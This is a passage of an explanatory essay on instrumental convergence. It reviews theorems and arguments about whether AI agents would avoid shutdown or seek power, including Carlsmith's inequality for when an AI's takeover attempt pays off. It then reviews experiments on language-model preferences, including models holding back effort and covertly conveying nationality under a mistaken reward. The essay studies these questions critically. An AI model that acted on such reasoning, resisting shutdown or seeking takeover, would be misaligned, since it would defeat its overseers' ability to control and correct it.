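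| Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes each outcome with probability proportional to e to the power of its utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth player accepts any outcome that is good enough, but it still never favours the ghost. The prediction that agents will avoid shutdown therefore holds even for agents that don't maximise, at least when every permutation counts equally. The prediction of unlimited resource acquisition is less robust, because it would fail for an agent content with 99% confidence in its paperclip count.

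But the table also shows that the result has little to do with skill at choosing means. Averaged over the six assignments, a player survives two-thirds of the time whether it always takes the best outcome, always takes the worst, or picks at random among all three. Players usually survive because there are two fruits and one ghost. The theorems therefore don't test Bostrom's idea that intelligence itself leads agents to convergent subgoals.

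Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. This condition is close to the claim that agents judge means only by how well they serve their ends. An assistant that obeys every stop instruction, whatever its task, doesn't satisfy it. Such an assistant can be completely retargetable between tasks, such as booking a room and writing a report, but no change of task will make it ignore a stop instruction, so the theorem doesn't apply to its choice about shutdown.

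It also matters whether the parameter applies to immediate actions or to the states they can lead to. Suppose a player has five possible moves and only one of them avoids immediate death. If we permute the rewards of the moves, the player is four times as likely to choose a fatal move as the safe one. If we permute the rewards of the states it could eventually reach, it will usually choose the safe move, because far more of those states can be reached through it. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if we can retarget them only between immediate actions.

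### How training would have to pick goals

To apply the theorem to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision-making procedure and the reward function as its parameter. Training is then retargetable if changing the reward function can change where the trained agent ends up. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. The reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards will produce an agent that fetches a sword from another room. A better algorithm might produce an agent that stays in the first room for the key when the key is worth more than the sword, and one that leaves for the sword when the rewards are swapped.

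They infer from this that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. Developers have a reason to want retargetability, because a method that can teach an agent to do many different things is more useful. The game is also an example of how weak agents can seem safe. We can't infer from DQN's failure to leave the first room what most reward functions would favour if it could explore properly.

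Extending the results from games to real agents requires further assumptions, which Turner and Tadepalli describe as speculation. They suppose that a capable trained agent may represent goals internally and use its model of the world to pursue them. They also suppose that different reward settings would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change what that person cares about. The agent's goal need not be reward itself, but permuting the rewards has to change the agent's goals enough to turn agents that accept shutdown into agents that avoid it. Even then, the result is a count of possible reward settings, and developers use only a few of those, which they don't pick at random.

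Language models only partly fit these assumptions. Text prediction and preference training give a model many dispositions before reinforcement learning begins, and a new reward may not change them all. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded their loan model for mentioning nationality, it continued to convey nationality covertly through its tone. In that respect, the training process was less retargetable than the theorem requires. More exploration or longer training might have changed the result, as Turner and Tadepalli would predict.

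Turner has since agreed with a critic that it was a mistake to focus on policies that are optimal for a reward function. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan with goals represented inside them. We could look for such an agent's goals directly, or watch how it behaves when a stop instruction conflicts with its task. If we learned that the office assistant cared only about its user having a room, we could predict, without using the theorems' permutations, that it would avoid shutdown until it had booked one.

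## From useful means to means an agent will take

An assistant that cares only about one room is easy to predict because nothing pulls against its reason to keep running. Most agents we know of care about many things, so learning that something would be useful to them doesn't tell us whether they will go after it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers both points in one sentence, inferring that agents are likely to pursue certain things from the fact that those things would help them. Thorstad separates the two and adds a third claim, which any argument for catastrophe also needs:

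- Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

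Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help with many of his goals, and he works for a salary to get it. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

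To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, we therefore need to know what else an agent cares about and what it would lose by pursuing the goal. To get to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, we also need to know how much of everything else it would sacrifice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power needn't obliterate all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. This is reassuring only if the state has little to gain from obliterating its competitors, since a large enough gain can outweigh a modest concern.

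### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much we can infer about an agent without knowing what it wants. He points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Replying that a superintelligence could get rich with little sacrifice already assumes something about its desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

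Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Her utility function *D* measures how well each world *W*, a complete way things might turn out, would satisfy her desires. To represent our ignorance of those desires, Gallow draws *D*(*W*) at random for each world. The draws are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. In a decision with *n* options, he says that rationality biases Sia toward an option if she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it. By this standard, even an 11% chance of choosing one of ten options counts as a bias.

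If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, *A* and *B*, there is no bias toward either, even if one of them involves gathering energy or surviving. For any desires that make *A* better than *B*, there are equally probable desires that make *B* better than *A*. We get these by reflecting the value of every world around the average, so that a world 3 above it becomes a world 3 below it. Each act is therefore better half the time.

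With three or more options, Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one world for certain, while a third leads to either of two other worlds on the toss of a coin, and we draw the value of each world from a normal distribution. The third act's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single random number. Sia therefore chooses it about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time. The bias can be much larger when there are many options. If nine acts have certain results and a tenth could lead almost anywhere, the tenth is worth about the average, so Sia chooses it only if all nine others are worse than average, which happens about once in 500 times.

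Gallow also finds that Sia is biased toward keeping her present desires, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. This bias has exceptions. For example, Sia's only goal might be to press the left-hand button as often as possible. If pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing that one restores her original goal, then changing her goal is the best way to achieve it.

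The last bias is toward acts that leave more choices for later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved about keeping options open. But it can conflict with the bias against chance. In a forum discussion of his paper, Gallow noted that more plans start by seeking power, which makes Sia more likely to follow one of them, but that these plans are also less predictable, which makes her less likely to follow one. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in the case under discussion, and either can be. Suppose one first move leaves Sia with two plans whose results are certain, and another leaves her with three plans that could each lead almost anywhere. Those three are all worth about the average, so she makes the second move only if both certain results are below average. That happens one time in four, so she usually makes the first move, even though it leaves her with fewer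 plans.

Gallow finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

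The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that an agent's desires about different worlds are drawn independently. As one reader of a draft objected, agents usually value similar worlds similarly. An agent that likes coins will like nearly all the worlds with a million coins, and may well want energy to make them. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we should treat Sia's desires as random, and he thinks it fair to suspect that an agent trained for a task would be more likely to want to perform it. His results are therefore a good reply to anyone who tries to derive resource-seeking solely from our ignorance of an agent's desires, but we can learn much less from them about an agent trained to make coins.

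### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He describes an agent's situation as a decision tree, whose branches are choices and chance events and whose tips are final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. He defines the agent's power as the set of lotteries it can choose from, so a position with a larger set gives it more power.

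Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he draws its utility function at random under three conditions. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any reordering of it, every range of assignments is possible, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The table lists four ways position A can give more power than position B, and what he proves about an agent that must choose between them.

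| Sense of "more power" | What it requires | How likely the agent is to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | More likely than B |
| Interiority | One can shift the probabilities in any of B's lotteries slightly, in any direction, and A still offers the result | Certain, or as good as certain |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after relabelling the outcomes in B's lotteries | At least as likely as B |
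| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after relabelling the outcomes in B's lotteries | More likely than B |

The result for interiority is the strongest and is easy to prove. Because the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, it could improve the best lottery in B by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A includes this improved lottery, so the agent prefers A, whatever its goals are.

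Gallow had warned that results of this kind can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also bear on what an agent would give up for power. If A gives more power in the sense of interiority, any such agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach A.

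Tarsney also uses the results to support some items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from doing nothing. If a surviving agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power and usually more. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so the information never reduces its power. He finds the case for resources more tenuous, because it assumes they help with every end an agent might have.

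The argument about survival depends on the assumption that a destroyed agent and an idle one lead to the same outcomes. This assumption is often false for an AI system. If the office assistant is still running, its developers may keep paying for and monitoring it, and may put off installing a better model. An agent that wants the better model installed can't achieve this by staying on and doing nothing.

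### A veto or a request

In many choices, neither option gives more power in any of Tarsney's four senses. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A small version of his proof needs only four meeting rooms. Suppose that the office manager assigns one of them at random, and that the assistant can have one of two privileges:

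- With a veto, it rules out one room, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3.
- With a request, it names one room, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

In the sense of interiority, either privilege gives more power than having none, but neither gives more than the other, even if the rooms are relabelled. Only the veto can reduce a room's probability to zero, and only the request can raise one to 1/2.

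Which privilege is better depends on the user. If three rooms would suit him perfectly, with utility 1, and the fourth is useless, with utility 0, the veto is worth 1 and the request 5/6. If only one room has the projector he needs and the other three are useless, the veto is worth 1/3 and the request 1/2. In the second case, an assistant with neither privilege has a 1/4 chance of getting the right room, so it would accept up to a 50% chance of ending up with no usable room in exchange for the right to make a request.

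More generally, give the best room utility 1, the worst utility 0, and the other two utilities *x* and *y*. Then

EU(veto) = (1 + *x* + *y*) / 3

EU(request) = 1/2 + (*x* + *y*) / 6

and the veto is better exactly when *x* + *y* is greater than 1. Tarsney describes this as a difference between agents that are easy to please, which want protection from a few bad outcomes, and agents that are hard to please, which want to make a few good outcomes more likely. To predict which privilege the assistant will choose, we have to know roughly which kind of agent it is.

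The difficulty mostly disappears when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An assistant that can pick the room gets utility 1 whatever its user needs, and no other privilege can beat that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose the assistant can give its chosen room a 94% probability and each of the others 2%. For the user who needs the projector, this is worth 0.94, far more than either the veto or the request. For the user who would accept three of the rooms, it is worth 0.98, slightly less than the veto.

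Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they can already expect very good results without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. If AI agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will usually be risky and will mean giving up other attractive options. One agent's power, in his sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks agents become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

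### More useful than what?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a difficulty that comes before any of these calculations. According to Bostrom, acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal, and an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals. Bostrom seems to mean by "promote" that acquiring resources makes the agent more likely to succeed. Sharadin asks what baseline that likelihood is being compared with.

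The obvious tests of whether an action promotes a goal all fail. One test is whether the action makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing, because the department rejects anyone who follows up. Doing nothing is the best thing he can do for his goal, but it fails the test because it can't make success more likely than itself. Another test is whether the action makes the goal more likely than not doing that action would. Suppose instead that writing to either the chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and that he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances, even though an action that guarantees a goal surely promotes it.

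Sharadin's solution is to say that an action only ever promotes a goal in comparison with some other action. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes goal *G* if and only if

P(*G* | φ) > P(*G* | ψ)

So the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless it specifies what acquiring them is being compared with. Suppose the office assistant needs the room this afternoon. It has a 5% chance of getting the room in time if it does nothing, a 10% chance if it spends the next few hours acquiring computing power and access to other systems, and a 70% chance if it asks the colleague. Acquiring resources promotes its goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with asking.

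A defender of convergence can accept this and say that acquiring resources is more useful than most of what an agent might do. But a maximiser takes the best option, so predicting that it will acquire resources requires the much stronger claim that doing so is better than its best alternative. Sharadin also thinks that any reasons agents have to acquire extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak.

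### When trying to take over pays

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes the comparison with the best alternative explicit. He concentrates on the extreme case of an AI that tries to take over the world, but his framework also applies to milder behaviour such as interfering with shutdown. Incentives matter only if several conditions hold. The AI must be able to plan, its behaviour on this occasion must come from planning, and it must stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. Its search must also include plans for taking over. A person fetching coffee, for example, doesn't usually consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it. Finally, the AI must care about results in the world, and far enough ahead for a takeover to help. If it only wanted to get coffee within five minutes, a takeover would take too long to be useful.

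If these conditions hold, Carlsmith thinks the decision depends on five factors. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, *S* the value it places on the world it would then control, *I* how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, *F* the value it places on trying and failing, and *B* the value of the best option that doesn't involve a takeover. We can then write the condition for an attempt to be worthwhile as

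*p* × (*S* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

Suppose the AI has no inhibitions and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and its best harmless option at 0.9. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it values failure at −1, perhaps because its developers would replace it with a model that has the opposite goals, the chance has to be above 95%. If its dislike of the necessary deception and violence lowers the value of a takeover by 0.2, even certain success is worth only 0.8, so it never tries. Thorstad's attitude to bank robbery is an inhibition of this kind.

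Carlsmith uses the framework to restate the classic argument in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In a variant of Bostrom's 32-paperclip example, the AI needs to make only one paperclip, but takes over the world to keep checking that it has. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to such an AI, its best harmless option might be worth 0.999, so it gains almost nothing by taking over. It will try only if it is more than 99.9% likely to succeed and success would require it to give up practically nothing. The classic argument therefore depends on the AI being so powerful that it can take over very easily and in many different ways, including some that don't violate its inhibitions. Carlsmith thinks many people who dismiss the danger really doubt that any AI will be that powerful.

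Even a very powerful AI may not choose to take over, because it has to want the kind of takeover it could achieve. You might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if you could only get it by first destroying it with nuclear weapons. The AI's other desires also matter. Suppose you want to make one paperclip and also to spend the coming week with your family. If taking over the world would mean a month of hacking and construction work away from home, you will probably prefer to stay home and be slightly less sure of getting the paperclip made. A defender of the takeover argument could reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over and still have its week at home, but that assumes even more power.

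Nobody knows the five values for a future system, so the framework isn't a forecast. But it is better to argue about those values than about whether power is useful in general. Developers can try to lower *p* by limiting an agent's access to important systems, or to raise *I* through training. They can also raise *B* by giving the agent more of what it wants when it cooperates.

### Many values instead of one

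Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the convergence argument starts with a mistake, before any claim about incentives, by assuming that an intelligent agent serves a single utility function. Someone buying a product considers its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment, and could add to this list without limit. These criteria conflict, nobody can say exactly how much each should count, and people aren't aware of many of the values they rely on. Heylighen draws on the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who argued that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. An animal that pursued food at the expense of water, rest and safety would soon die.

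Heylighen thinks an agent needs its many values to act intelligently, because it uses them to judge what is relevant. Without them, it would have far too many possible consequences to consider, which AI researchers call the frame problem. Thirty yes-or-no features of a situation already give more than a billion combinations. He concludes that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function, and that this rules out convergence on instrumental values. He thinks language models avoid the problem because they absorbed human values along with human knowledge from their training texts. They also get their goals from users' prompts, and lack the drive to maintain themselves that natural selection gave to living things.

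The argument about computation would also rule out instrumental reasoning in humans, who can't calculate a complete utility function either. Yet many humans pursue money and power effectively. An agent can notice, without evaluating every possible future, that it can't finish a report once someone has switched it off. It also doesn't need an evolved drive to survive, because the claim about instrumental goals is that a task given in a prompt can provide a reason to keep running.

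Heylighen's account of values is more persuasive as an account of restraint. If an agent wants many things kept within acceptable limits, an ordinary working day may satisfy nearly all of those wants, so the agent's best harmless option is worth a lot to it. A takeover would also push many of those things outside their limits. But having many values doesn't guarantee restraint. Suppose an agent has 99 values that are easy to satisfy and one that calls for as many coins as possible. After satisfying the 99, it can still use every further resource to get more coins. Whether it seizes those resources depends on whether doing so conflicts with any of the 99, and on how much those values count.

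### Weak tendencies in very capable agents

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for expecting the worst in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems end up with preferences that nobody chose. On their account, a superintelligence with such preferences would use the matter and energy that people need to live for its own ends, and everyone would die as a side effect. In Carlsmith's terms, they expect *p* to be close to 1, *I* close to 0, and *B* well below what the system could get by taking everything.

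If they are right about that, it hardly matters that Gallow's biases are weak. He asks whether an agent with *n* options is more likely than 1/*n* to choose a particular one, but the people affected care about how likely it is to choose that option at all. If an unbiased agent had three options and one was disastrous, the one-in-three chance of disaster would still be intolerable. Tarsney likewise says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A small tendency could also matter if many agents had the opportunity to act on it. If each of twenty agents had an independent 5% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

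But these are reasons to care about a tendency once we have evidence for it, and they don't show how large it is. The 1/*n* figure depends on how finely we divide up the options, as does the count of endings in Thorstad's Dreamland. "Take over" might be one option in three, or one in fifty-two if we list fifty ways of asking the colleague. The 5% figure would have to come from somewhere else, such as an argument about training. And if the twenty agents were copies of one model, their choices would not be independent, so all of them might try or none might.

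Greater capability also makes an assistant's best harmless option more valuable, in addition to changing its chance of success. A very capable assistant could get the room without overriding anybody, for instance by finding a time that suits everyone. This helps if the assistant can achieve its goals within human society, but not much if it wants something that takes up all the available energy, because no harmless option could then be nearly as good as a takeover.

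The disagreement is therefore largely about how far an agent's goals will end up from those its developers intended. Thorstad accepts that some distance is likely, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned and threatens nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that achieving it could outweigh disempowerment. Researchers have found many smaller failures. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

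He also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider doing this. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is good evidence that a language model doesn't interpret an instruction as literally as Russell's machine did. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because GPT-4o had no way to give anyone tumours and nothing to gain from doing so.

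## Measuring whether models have consistent preferences and goals

Thorstad gave GPT-4o one imagined case, but a single answer can't show whether a model's preferences are consistent. Researchers have therefore asked models thousands of questions and checked whether the answers conflicted. They have also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer, and whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of some other goal. Most of these experiments used models released in 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

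### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, chosen to be as informative as they could make them. They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

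A model often gives different answers to the same question, so an ordinary utility function can't describe its choices exactly. Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model instead. It treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and standard deviation σ(*x*), and assumes that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. Then

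P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose the parrot has mean utility 1.5 and standard deviation 0.6, while a coffee mug has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The gap between the means is 1, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. A gap of one standard deviation means that the model chooses the parrot about 84% of the time, or 17 times in 20. With half that gap it would choose the parrot 69% of the time, and with twice the gap 98%.

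Any behaviour fits some utility function if we choose the function afterwards, but this method largely avoids that problem. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, fitted utilities to some pairs of outcomes and used them to predict the model's usual choice in other pairs, so the fit can fail. The predictions were right 50.3% of the time for a program that answers at random, while they report 92.0% for GPT-4o.

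The predictions also tended to be better for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models had circular preferences less often, and Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%, compared with about a third for random answers. This is good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences are mostly transitive.

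The evidence on completeness is weaker. The researchers took a model's average confidence as a sign of completeness, and GPT-4o's was 90.3%. But the format forces a choice, so a model can't report a preferential gap. Following Thornley, researchers could instead find a pair of options between which the model splits evenly, improve one slightly, and see whether the even split remains. If it did, that would suggest a preferential gap, which would appear in the fitted utilities only as a large standard deviation.

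Mazeika and colleagues also used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, on three Llama models. In the smallest model, the probes predicted preferences hardly better than chance. In the largest, with 70 billion parameters, they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The largest model therefore contains information that tracks utility, although a probe can also pick up information the model doesn't use when choosing. More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, the utility fit may partly measure how well a model has learned what people consider good and bad.

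Other tests have had similar results. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several of them, including work from 2023 in which GPT-3.5's spending choices mostly satisfied economists' consistency conditions. In other work it describes, later generations of models departed less from rational choice. It also cites a finding that models misapply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, though training greatly reduces the error.

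### Gambles, means and free answers

If a model maximises expected utility and assigns utility 1 to getting $100 and 0 to getting nothing, it should assign 0.5 to a 50% chance of $100. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error relative to this pattern shrank as models became more capable. They saw the same trend when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility a model assigns to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility it assigns to the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the chances it gives them. A shrinking error is weaker evidence than a small one, but defenders of the maximiser model would expect this trend.

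To test whether models value some outcomes as means to others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out and leaves the company. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models' utilities were closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the utilities reflect information the models have learned about causes and effects.

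This isn't yet evidence that models choose means to ends of their own, since the career is Bob's and a model can rate his options correctly without taking any action. A test with open-ended questions comes closer to a choice. For instance, the researchers asked models which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared each answer with the model's fitted utilities for all the paintings. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing, but the utilities still didn't predict a good share of the answers.

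The researchers also labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. More capable models had utilities slightly more favourable to non-coercive power (a correlation of 0.33) and less favourable to coercive power (−0.52). Bostrom's convergence thesis doesn't predict this difference, because coercive power is also useful for many goals.

One finding by Mazeika and colleagues conflicts with the idea of a consistent agent. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, its answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which a delay of *t* months divides the value of money by 1 + *kt*. If *k* were 0.1, for example, the model would prefer $1,000 now to $1,400 in six months, because the later sum would be worth only 1,400 / 1.6 = $875 to it. But if both payments were two years further off, they would be worth $294 and $350, so it would prefer the larger one. Such an agent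 would plan to wait for the $1,400, then choose the $1,000 once it became available. The researchers take the hyperbolic curve as a sign that models care considerably about the distant future. The curve also implies preferences that reverse as time passes, although the researchers did not observe a reversal, since they asked each question separately.

### Wording, order and indifference

The researchers used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve

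U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives saved. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to make this trade, and the method can turn a mild leaning into a dramatic number. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* = 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. Yet if the difference in utilities has a standard deviation of 1, a model with these utilities would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time.

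*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had models rate the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the scores were much more uniform. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. The paper concludes that such answers are largely products of how researchers ask. That goes a little too far, because a model with no leaning should split its forced choices evenly. More likely, the models have a weak leaning toward some countries and a stronger tendency to avoid ranking them when they can. If so, an observer needs to know whether a situation allows neutrality before using the exchange rates to predict what a model will do.

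Critics also noticed that models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. The researchers average over both orders, and they replied that always answering "A" is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. This is reasonable when a model always answers "A" to a particular pair, since each option then averages exactly 50%. But if a model chooses the parrot every time it comes first and 60% of the time it comes second, the average is 80%, which counts in the fit as a steady preference with some noise. An assistant that meets its options in only one order will choose the parrot either 100% or 60% of the time, depending on the order, rather than 80%.

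Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* informally repeated the exchange-rate exercise on later models. A commenter on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* thought that models probably do have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but that the size of these preferences, and probably their direction, changes with the framing. The commenter pointed out that the prompts ask which state of the world a model would rather hear about, not which one it would bring about if it could, and considered "utility maximizer" a large overstatement.

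Wording can greatly affect models' shopping choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%. A maximiser could respond to that cue and still be consistent, because people buying a treat usually want something better. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised premium choices by 36%, the smallest effect in the experiment. This effect is harder to defend, because the money is worth the same. Sensible interpretation of the request may therefore explain some of the sensitivity to wording, but not all of it.

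Models' estimated preferences also change when they play games with one another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off questions with those estimated from strategic choices. Every model put a high weight on environmental outcomes in the one-off questions. In the games, the weights on environmental outcomes and on the partner's payoff were both much lower. An office assistant that rates its colleagues' interests highly in a questionnaire might therefore bargain hard with them over a room.

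Developers also use models to judge what a described person would prefer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single stable utility could reproduce the average of those judgments. A model could represent someone else's preferences inconsistently while being consistent about its own.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for things they want, as people usually do. They used seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with religions, animal species, countries and policies as the outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and type of outcome. The earlier finding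 about consistent choices therefore also holds for these 2026 models.

They then told each model that it was in a writing competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared a text written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without seeing what was at stake. Over 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

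The models could have written better. Texts written with an added instruction to try as hard as possible won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful reduced the win rate to 40.5% compared with mentioning no outcome, so the models seem to have held back.

Readers of Ackerman's forum post on the work, *Do LLMs have desires*, suggested that the models may have realised the competition was fake. Ackerman answered that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first answer is weaker, because models are trained to avoid helping with certain kinds of request and may do so even if they don't believe the sponsor exists, whereas trying harder to save lives would depend on that belief.

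Ackerman concludes that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind are likely not a safety concern. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because preferences could influence what a model recommends or refuses without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The result does count against inferring a final goal from a well-fitting utility function, because a maximiser that valued saving a thousand lives and believed the offer would have made the extra effort it was evidently capable of.

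In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer preferences from decisions instead of rankings. They ask a model for its probabilities and its choice, then look for the penalties that would best explain the choice given those probabilities. With the office assistant, one could record how likely it thinks the colleague is to swap and whether it asks or cancels, then work out the penalty it attaches to overriding her. Because the method measures beliefs separately, it is less likely to mistake a false belief for an odd preference.

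### How fully models use their abilities

Zhou and Ackerman's models improved when told to try harder, so they hadn't been doing their best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had measured this shortfall directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

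GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀])

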